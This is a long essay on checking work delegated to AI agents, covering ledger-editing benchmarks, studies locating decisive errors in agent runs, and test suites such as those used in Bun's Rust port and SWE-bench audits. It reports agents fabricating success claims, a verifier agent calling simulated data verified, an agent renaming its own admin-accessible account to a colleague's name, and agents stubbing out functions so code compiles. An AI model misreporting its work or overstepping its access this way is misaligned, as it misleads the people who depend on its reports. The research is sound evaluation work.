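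The formula also leaves out the harm if someone uses a damaged ledger between two checkpoints. So there should always be a checkpoint before anyone relies on the file, for example before the accountant files a tax return from it, however recent the last one was. An extra checkpoint makes sense after a kind of edit the model hasn't yet made to this document, since varied edits caused most of the damage. Edits that reorganise the whole document, such as splitting and merging it, were somewhat riskier than local changes. But the correlation was very weak, at −0.08, so a local change isn't a reason to skip a check.

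### What to compare

In the benchmark, the document should be identical to the original after every round trip, but real edits are supposed to change it. A plain comparison will therefore show hundreds of differences, nearly all of them intended. The owner needs to compare what the edit should have left unchanged. For example, after invoices are split into files by category, every invoice number should appear in exactly one file, the dates and amounts should be the same as before, and the files' totals should add up to the old total. A short program can check all of this. Like the benchmark's parsers, it works because someone decided beforehand which parts of the document matter.

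She could also use the round trip as a check by asking a fresh session to merge the split files and comparing the result with the version she saved. This takes one more request and needs no list of rules. It has the blind spot described earlier, so it would wrongly accept the split with the misfiled train ticket. It can also wrongly reject a good split if the merge goes wrong.

General-purpose software is unreliable for judging the similarity between the original and edited documents. Laban and colleagues compared their parser-based scores with several ready-made measures, including one that counts changed characters and others that compare overall meaning. They also had GPT 5.4 rate how equivalent two documents were on a scale of 0 to 100. In the harder cases, the edited document was roughly as long as the original, so large deletions couldn't reveal the damage. GPT 5.4 did best on these,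 but it captured only about 22% of the variance in the parser-based score. With the easy cases included, it captured about 40%.

The character-counting measure marked harmless formatting changes as damage, while GPT 5.4 tended to give high ratings to documents that looked right but contained serious errors. The second tendency is the dangerous one for the owner. The parsers may account for part of the disagreement, since they depend on choices such as the 40% for ingredients, and the researchers concede that the parsers probably miss some errors. A GPT 5.4 rating cost less than half a cent, which was too expensive for a benchmark with so many comparisons but is negligible for a single ledger. The owner may find it useful as an extra warning, as long as she doesn't treat a high rating as a pass.

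### Microsoft's clarification

The paper attracted enough attention that its three authors, who work at Microsoft, published a clarification on 15 May 2026, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Microsoft Research). It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of delegation with limited human checking between steps. The authors stand by their results, giving losses of roughly 19–34% for strong models and less than 1% on average for Python. But they say that they used a simplified harness, that they did not measure user satisfaction or task completion, and that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and field-specific tools.

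This is fair but incomplete. In the relays, nobody looked at the document for 20 interactions, and a person who opened the ledger after a critical failure would sometimes have noticed. But the clarification includes no measurements of production systems, so it doesn't show how much of the damage they prevent. A verification loop also needs some way to tell a good document from a bad one. If it relies on a model's overall impression, it may pass the same plausible-looking errors that GPT 5.4 rated too highly.

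The newest model in the experiment dates from March 2026, and its successors seem to have no published DELEGATE-52 scores. They probably do better, since the November 2024 version of GPT 4o ended at 14.7% and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, reached 71.5%. It is hard to guess how much better from other benchmarks, because the scores of GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 started at the same point and then diverged widely.

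### Keeping the records out of the model's hands

The travel company AwardWise provides one example of field-specific design. Its agent finds flights that customers can book with loyalty points. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026) compares two versions of this agent. In the first, the model received the full table of flights and wrote out a new table whenever the customer asked for a change, such as "only afternoon departures". In the second, which the company uses, the software stored the table. The model only translated the request into a filter, and ordinary code applied the filter to the stored records.

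Over 24 conversations, the version that rewrote the table got 46% of the follow-up requests entirely right, and the version with stored records got 92%. The difference grew with table size. When the model had to rewrite the table, it succeeded 83% of the time with five rows and 6% of the time with 100, while the version with stored records made no mistakes in that test. A request's position in the conversation had no detectable effect.

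Hoang also tested whether errors built up faster over a conversation than the compounding formula predicts, and found no sign that they did. The test was weak because the rewriting version failed so often that the formula already predicted a nearly 100% chance of error. But failures were not independent, because a garbled table became the input for the next request and made another failure more likely.

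Hoang works for the company whose product he measured, and most of the results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model. Filtering flights is also easier to hand over to code than many of the DELEGATE-52 edits, which require the model to read and interpret the text. Still, the design changes what a person has to check. A model that rewrites a table of 100 flights may get any field wrong, but if it only writes a filter, every row the customer sees is a real record, and the remaining risk is that the model misunderstood the request.

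The owner could set up her category split the same way. The model would return only a list of invoice numbers with a category for each, and a program would move the entries. The model would still have to read every invoice and could still misfile the train ticket, but it could no longer change a date or an amount. She would then only have to check the category column.

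## Agent runs: from the first mistake to the first visible sign

Unlike an edited ledger, most agent runs have no original to compare against, so anyone who wants to know what went wrong has to work from the trajectory.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark in which agents do office work in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where a code repository was, copy it and start a server. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". Then it sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, and after 22 minutes the run ended with nothing copied.

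The agent's mistake was deciding to rename an account instead of searching the staff directory. Two of its observations contained evidence of the problem, but it reacted to neither. The symptom was waiting, which took up most of the agent's 98 actions.

An outcome check would reject this run at once because no server is running. It would probably miss the renamed account, which the agent never changed back, and it wouldn't show why the run failed. To find out why, someone has to read back past 81 turns of waiting to the few steps that caused the failure.

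### Three moments in a failed run

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how long mistakes usually stay hidden when agents work by typing commands into a terminal. The study covers 1,794 complete runs, with more than 63,000 steps, by seven models in three harnesses. The agents worked on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that scores only the final state of the computer. Of the runs, 1,184 failed, probably a larger share than with today's models, since the models studied date from 2025.

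For each failed run, the annotators marked three moments:

- The decisive error, which determined the failure. Other mistakes may come before it.
- Lock-in, the point after which the agent never got back on course.
- The first observable sign that something was wrong, such as an error message.

Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7 and reached lock-in by about step 12. The median first visible sign came at about step 16, and the median failed run lasted 27 steps. The first-sign figure excludes runs that failed without a visible sign.

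Within a single run, the median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was one step, so the chance to recover was usually shorter than the five steps between these medians (steps 7 and 12) suggest. There was no gap in 39% of the runs, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then read each run in full and decided the final labels. They agreed closely on the timing of all three moments, though working from the same draft probably helped. Lock-in is the least certain of the three, because the annotators inferred it from the agent's failure to recover, and on another attempt the agent might have recovered from the same point.

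In one run, GPT-5 had to find a repository and build a website inside it. At step 2 it searched for the repository and tried to move into its folder. The command printed nothing, and the agent took this to mean that it had worked. The search had probably found nothing, in which case the command would have left the agent in the same folder without an error message. By step 6 the agent had settled on the wrong folder, and it then wrote every page of the site there. The first error message came at step 23, when the agent tried to save the site in a repository that wasn't there. Printing the name of the current folder at step 3 would have exposed the mistake.

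This kind of mistake was typical. In 58% of the failed runs, the agent already had access to the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. Lack of knowledge or skill explained 33%, and obstacles in the environment explained most of the rest. The most common single cause, at 31%, was a false premise, meaning an assumption about the task or the computer that the agent hadn't verified.

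In another run, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder. It ran a two-part command, the first part to create the folder and the second to create a user group with a program called sudo. It got an error because sudo wasn't found, and concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder. But the shell runs the second part of such a command only if the first succeeds, so the error was evidence that the folder had been created. The agent set up another folder in the wrong place and carefully checked the permissions on that one.

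Only 18% of the failed runs stopped soon after lock-in. In 24%, the agent noticed that something was wrong but kept trying to fix the wrong cause, for a median of 21 more steps. In 28%, it mostly ran checks that could no longer change the result. At some point in 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success based on fabricated evidence, and 84% of these fabrications began at or after lock-in. An agent's closing report is therefore least reliable when the run has failed and the owner most needs to know that.

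### Evidence that nobody acted on

Wang and colleagues use the Alex Turner run only as an illustration. Their data come from 95 failed runs by systems in which several agents work together. Of these, 88 come from Who&When, a 2025 collection of failed runs on research and question-answering tasks. For each run, Wang and colleagues recorded where the fault entered, where it became visible, and whether anything in between contradicted it.

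In the Who&When runs, the first mistake occurred a median of 18% of the way through, and the first visible sign of it came a median of 67% of the run later. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent whose job was to verify results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

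Noticing a problem didn't help much either. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, and the usual response was to make a new plan or try again. None of these responses fully removed the error. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the same loop came back in another form.

These figures need some caution because an AI model, Claude, did all the annotation, and the researchers have no measure of how far people would agree with it. In 59% of the Who&When runs, Claude placed the origin of the fault within one step of the decisive error that human annotators had previously marked. Many of the runs are also short. Two-thirds of those from Who&When have a median of nine steps, and 18% of the way through a nine-step run is the second step.

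The 88% also comes from failed runs alone. It leaves out runs that agents saved by acting on a warning, so it doesn't measure how often agents ignore evidence in general. Zhao and colleagues included successful runs and found that 71% of those had recovered from at least one mistake. Successful and failed runs contained warning signs about equally often (74% and 72%). When signs appeared, agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs, but in only 37% of the failed ones before lock-in. Part of this difference may be due to harder tasks, where the signs are more difficult to interpret. Still, it suggests that agents use contradicting evidence fairly often, and that failures are concentrated in runs where they don't.

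Both studies put the decisive error early, but its timing depends on the kind of work. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) annotated 486 failed runs from customer service and large coding tasks. Many of the decisive errors fell in the middle of the run or later, because the agents spent many steps asking the customer questions or reading code before they made a decision that could cause the run to fail. In the invoice job, the decisive error could come at the first invoice, when the agent decides how to read a date, or in the last week of December, when it matches a part-payment to the wrong bill.

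### Finding the decisive error afterwards

Suppose the owner knows that a run failed and wants to find its decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have saved it. She would have many mistakes to consider. In 50 failed runs that Qi and colleagues examined in detail, annotators found 381 mistakes, an average of 7.6 per run, only one of which was decisive in each run. The agents later repaired 62% of the other 331, and 7% did no harm. For example, one agent miscounted four search results as two, but nothing later depended on the count. The remaining 31% were still there at the end, and many of them would seem to be plausible causes of the failure.

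The steps after the decisive error can also look sensible. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that once an early mistake has corrupted the agent's understanding of the task, later steps may be reasonable given that understanding. The agent that built its website in the wrong folder wrote one page after another without making any new mistake. Someone who checks whether each step follows from the previous one would pass all of them.

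When Who&When appeared in 2025, strong models rarely identified the exact step that human annotators had marked. Qi and colleagues repeated the test with seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and compared them with their own method, TrajDebug. TrajDebug lists the mistakes in a run, discards those that the agent repaired or that did no harm, and chooses among the rest.

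| Failed runs | Average steps | Seven models, asked directly | TrajDebug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically assembled teams | 9 | 29–47% | 48% |
| Who&When, hand-built system | 52 | 12–28% | 22% |
| Customer service (τ²-Bench) | 29 | 42–53% | 53% |
| Large coding tasks (SWE-Bench Pro) | 120 | 7–17% | 24% |

The best method finds the exact step in only about a quarter of the longest runs. Rafi and colleagues' method, which traces how each step depends on earlier ones, reached 46% and 29% on the two parts of Who&When.

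In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) got better results on 102 failed coding runs averaging 52 steps. Their system identified the exact step in 52% of cases, compared with 30% for the best earlier methods, and came within three steps in 66%. It did no worse on runs of more than 70 steps than on shorter ones. But it had help that the owner wouldn't have. It could read the test that the agent's code failed and the error message, and the researchers had kept only runs with exactly one failed test, because several failures might have had several causes.

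All of these scores treat human labels as the right answer. People agree reasonably well on where the decisive error is, with a kappa of 0.78 in the study by Wang, Xie and Huo (1 means perfect agreement, 0 no better than chance). Qi and colleagues found agreement of 0.91 in customer service and 0.67 on the large coding tasks. But annotators can agree on a step and still overlook what ended the run. Wang and colleagues searched the logs and found that the model provider's content filter had crashed the main agent in 26 of the 58 runs from the hand-built system in Who&When. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Annotators blamed some other agent for 21 of those 25 failures, most often the web-browsing agent.

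Wang, Xie and Huo also tested their labels by replacing the labelled step with a corrected one in 30 randomly chosen runs and letting the agent continue from there. All 30 runs then succeeded. This is good evidence that correcting the labelled step is enough to save a run, but weaker evidence that the run went wrong there, since a person who writes the right diagnosis into a run might save it at several different points.

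### Measuring where a run was lost

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, avoided relying on anyone's reading of the trajectory. They rebuilt the state of the computer after a given step of a failed run, let the agent continue from there many times, and counted how often it succeeded. The share of successes estimates V(t), the agent's chance of success after step t with the steps it has left. The loss at step t is then

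loss = V(t − 1) − V(t)

In a failed run, the chance of success starts at the agent's usual success rate on the task and ends at zero, so the losses across all steps add up to that rate. If an agent normally solves a task 60% of the time, the losses total 60 percentage points. A step where the agent partly recovers counts as a negative loss. Shen and colleagues define the decisive step as the one with the largest loss.

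They applied this to 47 failed runs by an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, on real software bugs. Each run took about 331 continuations, so the method is practical for research but not for an owner with one failed run. Four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, read the runs and named the first mistake in each. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the step with the largest drop in the chance of success. The researchers measured that chance just before and just after 95 of the steps the models had blamed, and at 64 of them it didn't fall. A human annotator did somewhat better, but the chance still didn't fall at five of the ten steps tested. GPT-6 Astra also reported a mistake in eight of ten runs that had succeeded.

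The two studies measure different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the 30 successful repairs. Suppose an agent misdiagnoses a bug at step 10. It would nearly always notice this when it runs the tests, so its chance of success only falls from 50% to 48%. At step 30 it misreads a failed test and keeps the wrong diagnosis, and its chance falls to 5%. Step 10 is the decisive error under the usual definition, because correcting the diagnosis there would have saved the run, but most of the chance of success was lost at step 30.

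The owner needs step 10 to stop the same mistake from happening again, and step 30 to decide when to abandon a run and start afresh. Shen and colleagues calculated that starting afresh at the point their measurements indicated would raise the expected success rate from 44% to 57%. Starting afresh at the step a judge had blamed lowered it by three to eight points.

The measurements are fairly rough. The runs come from only 21 tasks, because the method needs tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. For most of the blamed steps, the researchers ran 16 continuations on each side, which is enough to detect a large loss but not to tell a small loss from none. Only four of the 95 steps had a loss of 20 points or more.

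In some runs, no single step explains the poor result. About two-thirds of the steps the judges named were in runs where no step accounted for half of the loss. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) also treats runs that fail without one decisive mistake as a separate category and leaves them out of its analysis of first mistakes. In such a run, the agent may read a few too many files, test a little too late and choose a slightly worse design, and correcting any one of these would not be enough. In the edited documents, by contrast, a few serious failures caused most of the damage.

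### Correct code that the agent later destroyed

The decisive error can also come after the agent has solved the task. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a method called TrajEval to compare 16,758 coding runs with reference solutions written by human programmers. In five failed runs, the agent wrote a fix identical to the reference and later overwrote it. When the researchers submitted those earlier fixes, all five passed the full set of tests.

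Five runs is a small number, but less extreme cases were more common. For one harness, the researchers examined 914 failures in which the agent had edited the right functions. In 97 of them, including the five, the agent overwrote or corrupted an earlier edit that had overlapped substantially with the reference. In another 266, the agent edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits survived.

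These cases are a problem for anyone who hopes to check only the start of a run, because a reviewer who checked halfway through would have found good work. Saving every version helps, as it did with the ledger, but someone still has to recognise the good one. Kim and colleagues could do so because they had the reference solution. When they used agreement among parallel runs instead, GPT-5's success rate rose by three percentage points, which may have been chance (p = 0.08).

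### Stepping in while the run is under way

If a decisive error usually leaves only a step or two for recovery, a person who waits for an error message will tend to step in too late. Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model could raise the alarm sooner. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the first part of a run, without knowing how it ended, and judged whether the run had already locked in. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught at most 29% of the runs that had locked in, and it flagged fewer than one failure in ten before lock-in.

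The result depended on what the model knew about the task. It caught 18% of the locked-in runs when it had only the task's name, and 29% when it also had the main requirements. Among failures where the agent had ignored a requirement, the share it caught rose from 3% to 22%. A run that breaks a rule looks normal to a reader who doesn't know the rule. The owner has an advantage because she knows what she asked for and probably knows how her suppliers write their dates.

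Before most of the work begins, she could have the agent process ten invoices from different suppliers and then list all its assumptions, including the date format for each supplier. She would have one page to read instead of several hundred. None of these studies tested such a list, but it seems worth a few minutes because false premises were the most common cause of failure on the terminal tasks. It wouldn't help with the part-payment in late December, or with any assumption the agent fails to identify.

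Returning an agent to an earlier state often isn't enough to fix a mistake. According to the annotation by Wang and colleagues, going back to just before the fault would have sufficed in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in something like the plan or the task description, so the agent would have carried it into the new attempt. An AI model made these judgements, and nobody reran the tasks to check them. They fit the Alex Turner run, though, where restoring the agent's own state would have left the account under the wrong name.

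### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

The compounding formula treats each step as a separate chance to fail, but an early mistake can affect later steps. Later steps may use its result, as when the agent builds a website in the wrong folder. In the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the agents kept and reused the faulty information in 74 of 95 cases. A model may also become more careless simply because its context contains its own past mistakes.

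Sinha and colleagues tested this second possibility in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a simple bookkeeping task of looking up numbers in a list each turn and adding them to a running total. They scored whether each addition was correct given the previous total, so an inherited wrong total didn't count as a new mistake. Then they wrote artificial histories in which a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured how well the model did on a later turn.

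The more mistakes the history contained, the more new ones the models made. The paper calls this self-conditioning. Larger models did this too, but models that reasoned at length before answering largely avoided it. Most agents now reason this way, so self-conditioning may be a smaller problem than it was when the paper appeared in 2025.

The bookkeeping task also gave the models no sign that anything was wrong. An agent in a terminal, by contrast, gets error messages, and it can learn from seeing a past mistake next to the message it caused. Many successful runs recovered from a mistake, which suggests that this often works. Whether earlier mistakes help or harm an agent probably depends on whether it can tell that they were mistakes.

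### What the time horizons show

If mistakes kept leading to more mistakes, the risk of failure would rise during a run. One way to look for this is to compare an agent's 50% and 80% time horizons. Under Ord's constant-risk model, the ratio between the two is the same for every agent:

ln(0.5) / ln(0.8) ≈ 3.1

If the risk rose as the work went on, the ratio would be smaller, because success rates would stay high on short tasks and then drop quickly. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of about 10.7, which is far above the prediction. Taken at face value, this would mean the risk falls steeply as a task goes on.

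The mix of easy and hard tasks described earlier can produce this ratio too. Suppose that, at every length, 60% of tasks are easy and the agent has a 96% chance of getting through each hour of human working time without failing. On the other 40%, the chance is only 24%. For 27-minute tasks, the success rate is

0.6 × 0.96^0.45 + 0.4 × 0.24^0.45 ≈ 0.80

where 0.45 is 27 minutes in hours. For 289-minute tasks, or 4.8 hours, the same calculation gives about 49%. These two success rates almost exactly match Claude Opus 4.5's horizons. The hard tasks pull down the success rate even at short lengths, which makes the 80% horizon short. At long lengths the agent fails nearly all of the hard tasks, but it still succeeds at most of the easy ones, and these keep the overall rate near 50%.

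The 60% and 96% are invented to fit, but real tasks do differ this much. Shen and colleagues ran their agent eight times on each of 150 software bugs, and it succeeded in 68% of runs. If every bug had been equally hard, the agent would have fixed about seven of them in all eight runs and almost certainly fixed every bug at least once. Instead, it fixed 77 bugs in all eight runs and never fixed 28. Some bugs take people longer than others, which explains part of the spread, but METR found a similar pattern with GPT-5 on tasks that take people roughly the same time.

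The horizons therefore can't show whether mistakes lead to more mistakes. Differences between tasks could hide a rising risk within each task, as the earlier analysis of repeated runs suggested for several frontier models.

The differences between tasks matter most to the owner after a failure. In the example with two kinds of task, an agent has a 49% chance of success on a five-hour job. If it fails, the job is probably one of the hard ones, and a second attempt has only about a 17% chance. Before she pays for another attempt and another check, it would help her to find out whether a false premise or some other correctable mistake caused the first failure.

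## Large code changes checked by tests

The owner could ask the agent to write a program that matches the invoices, instead of having it match them itself every year. She can't read code, but she can have the program tested. A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an answer that someone wrote down beforehand. For example, a test could give the program an invoice dated 04/03 from the supplier that puts the month first, and check that the program reads the date as 3 April. The test would expose the misread date within a second, and it could be run again after every later change to the program.

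Developers call a collection of such tests a test suite. Writing one takes time and some knowledge of what the program should do, but running it takes almost no effort. The suite takes equally long to run whether an agent wrote the code in ten steps or ten thousand.

### What a passing result leaves open

METR's *Research Update* (2025) reproduces a typical test suite, which a developer wrote for the JavaScript library stdlib-js. The suite tests a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emoji, some of which a computer stores as several characters. In one of the 26 checks, the function must take the first three characters of "hello" and return "hel". In another, it must take the second item from a tulip, a pizza and a pointing finger, and return the pizza. Other checks start from an empty text or count positions from the end.

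Every input in the suite is a text with whole numbers for the positions. An agent's version of the same function stops with an error message if it receives anything else, while the human version has no such safeguard. None of the 26 checks would show this difference.

Most programs accept far more inputs than anyone can test. A bug that appears for one input in 10,000 would escape 1,000 random tests about 90% of the time. Developers do better by choosing awkward inputs, such as emoji, but they can only test the ones they think of. This is a particular problem for security, because attackers look for inputs that nobody thought of. A formal proof can cover all possible inputs, but ordinary software rarely has one.

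Tests also don't check how the code is written. If an agent copies the same fifty lines into six places, the program may work perfectly until someone has to change all six copies. Working code can also duplicate something the project already has, or ignore the conventions that help other developers navigate it. The owner of a small program for her own use might not care about these problems, but in software that many people will maintain for years, they can determine whether the code is worth having.

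### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, has over 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language that requires programmers to release memory by hand. Many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks came from code that released memory too early, twice or not at all. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes when it turns source code into a program a computer can run.

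*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated all of Bun from Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner set up about 50 workflows, most of them loops in which one agent wrote or corrected code, two others reviewed it and a fourth applied their corrections. Up to 64 agents worked at once, and Sumner was the only engineer supervising them. He puts the cost at around $165,000 at the model's list price, and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

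The finished change added just over a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, reading it would take one person 2,000 hours, or about a working year. Sumner read a good deal of the Rust code next to the Zig original, but he relied mainly on other checks.

The most important check was Bun's existing test suite. The tests are written in TypeScript and run on Bun itself, so they work the same way whether Bun is written in Zig or Rust. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million comparisons. At first, 972 test files contained failures, but two days later only 23 did. Sumner accepted the change into the main version of Bun only after the whole suite had passed on six platforms. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and he confirmed by hand that the tests were running.

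The code had to compile before any tests could run, and the agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors. When Sumner told them to get everything to compile, they began replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which compiled but didn't do the functions' work. He added a rule for the reviewing agents, and the agents stopped doing this within hours.

The reviewing agents saw a change without the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and they had instructions to assume the change was wrong. In one case they found code that compiled and looked plausible but freed memory that another part of the program was still using. Sumner also checked whether the reviewers were catching real differences from the Zig code. When he found a problem, he usually changed the instructions and had the agents redo the work, so the correction reached every file with the same fault.

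The agents had first written a guide to translating Zig into Rust, which Sumner read and other agents reviewed. They tried it on three files before moving on to all 1,448. A mistaken rule in the guide would have affected the whole program, just as the misread date format affected every invoice from one supplier.

### Why it helped to have an old program

Nearly all of these checks depended on already having a working version of Bun. Its developers had decided what the program should do and written tests for it, independently of the agents. That independence matters because an agent that writes both the code and the tests can make the same mistake in both. For example, if it misreads 04/03 as 4 March, it may write a test that expects 4 March.

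Reviewers could also compare each Rust file with the Zig original. Checking whether the two did the same thing is easier than judging whether new code is good. Sumner kept the translation close to the original, with the same overall structure, so developers who knew the Zig code could find their way around the Rust version. This addressed much of the concern about readability and fit, which tests don't cover.

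A new program of the same size would have none of this. The owner's invoice program has no predecessor, so someone would have to write its tests from scratch. If a bookkeeper has already matched last year's accounts correctly, she could still test the program on those. It should reach the same matches, and any difference is worth checking. A company that replaces an old system can often check an agent's work more easily than one that builds something for the first time.

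### The defects that came to light

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one. That is about one per 28,000 lines of the original. All 19 had been fixed by then, and most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

One of these involved an assertion, a line that stops the program if some condition doesn't hold. In the Zig code, the code inside the assertion always ran. The Rust counterpart runs only in the debug version that developers use, and the compiler removes the entire line from the version that users get. This line also added a file to a list that Bun needs for reloading a web page while someone edits it, so reloading worked in the debug version but sometimes broke in the released one. Someone comparing the two lines could easily have missed the difference.

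Another regression came from a placeholder. The original code calculated how much space to reserve for long filenames, but the agents had temporarily used the number 64 instead. This lowered the limit from 8.4 million filenames to 270,272. Real projects exceeded the new limit, which the tests apparently never did.

The agents had left many notes in the code about things to finish or check. In June, Sumner (2026) worked through 2,327 of them in *Resolve the audited TODO(port)/TODO(b2)/PORT NOTE backlog*. Some were out of date, but others marked small bugs or work that nobody had verified. The test suite had passed while all of these were still there.

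Since the merge, the team has put the code through 11 rounds of security review with an AI tool. It also runs a fuzzer, a program that generates inputs and watches for crashes, on the parts of Bun that read files and other text. After 100 billion runs, fuzzing had led to about 15 proposed fixes. Fuzzing tests inputs that nobody chose, but it mostly finds crashes. It can't detect a wrong date unless someone has defined the right one.

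It is hard to tell how many defects the port caused beyond the 19. *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), a changelog entry, reports that the developers patched 36 reachable security issues in the week of the merge alone, but doesn't identify which were new. The release notes for Bun 1.4, the first regular version in Rust, list over 2,900 issues fixed since version 1.3, and Bun 1.4.1 fixed another 202. These totals are a poor measure of the defects the port caused because they include old bugs. Sumner had already counted 128 bugs that were present in the last Zig version and fixed in the Rust version.

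Version 1.4.1 changed how Bun confirms a server's identity before sending it data. The developers call the earlier behaviour an insecure default. It matched the behaviour of a function in Node.js, the older program Bun is meant to replace, so a test comparing the two would have passed.

Most of the figures come from Sumner, who works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes the model he used. Prisma, which runs its customers' applications on Bun, offers some outside support. It had struggled with memory leaks and lost database connections on the old version, and reports that the Rust version handled both. This is good evidence that the port works in practice. Sumner's count of 19 regressions is better read as a minimum, since most users had not yet moved to the new version when he made it.

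### Code that passes but isn't ready to use

Bun's tests had been used for years, and its old code settled most questions of style. A passing result means less for an ordinary change to a program. In the study that includes the emoji function, METR compared test results with a full review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. The original developers had taken 20 minutes to four hours per task, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task without seeing the tests.

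The agent's code passed the developers' tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and found that none could go into the project as it stood. All four passing submissions had too few tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, and one didn't do its main job correctly.

| Problem found in review | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
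|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The two groups look similar in every row except the first, so we can infer little about the rest of the work from the fact that it passed the tests. But the percentages are very rough because one group had only four submissions.

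METR estimated that the four would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the time the developers had needed for a typical task. They were false acceptances if a pass was supposed to mean that the code was ready, but they were still useful drafts. The harm depends on whether someone reviews the code before it is used. The two projects have unusually high standards, and METR's reviewers were not their maintainers.

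In a larger study, METR (2026) consulted maintainers, who decide what goes into a project. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem comes with two kinds of tests. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved, and others should pass before and after, to show that nothing else has broken. The agent sees only the problem description and the code.

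Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change (accept it into the project) without knowing whether a person or an AI model had written it.

Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68% of those. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores, and the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

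Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or failed to solve the problem, despite passing the tests. The maintainers' acceptance rate stayed nearly the same between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus. Many changes that would have failed the tests were replaced by ones that worked but were poorly written, so test scores improved more than the acceptance rate did.

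The comparison isn't quite fair to the models. They had one attempt, while a human developer normally revises in response to comments. METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code, and a better prompt or one round of feedback might have fixed many of the faults. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the models. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the share of unusable code has probably fallen since.

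### Tests that reject good code

Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and another team confirmed any fault they found. The reviewers concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had flaws in the tests or the description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

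In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. For example, one problem asked for a change to Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the problem description. A correct solution that used any other name would fail before the tests checked what the code does.

In another 18.8%, the tests covered behavior that the description didn't specify. One problem came from a human change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three faults. The problem description mentions only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed only the described fault and failed. The remaining 5.1% had other defects.

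OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. A test that rejects good solutions makes a problem hard to pass, so problems with bad tests were much more likely to be audited, and the 59.4% rate can't be applied to all 500. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, which is 16% of the whole set, and the true share is higher if any of the other 362 have such faults.

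METR's maintainers had also reviewed 31 changes that failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and would have accepted a change for only one of those problems. The two teams asked different questions, which may explain why this seems to conflict with OpenAI's result. OpenAI's engineers judged whether a test could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged particular solutions, many of which may have been wrong anyway. The maintainers also applied a standard that a third of the human-written changes didn't meet. The two samples came from different sets of problems as well.

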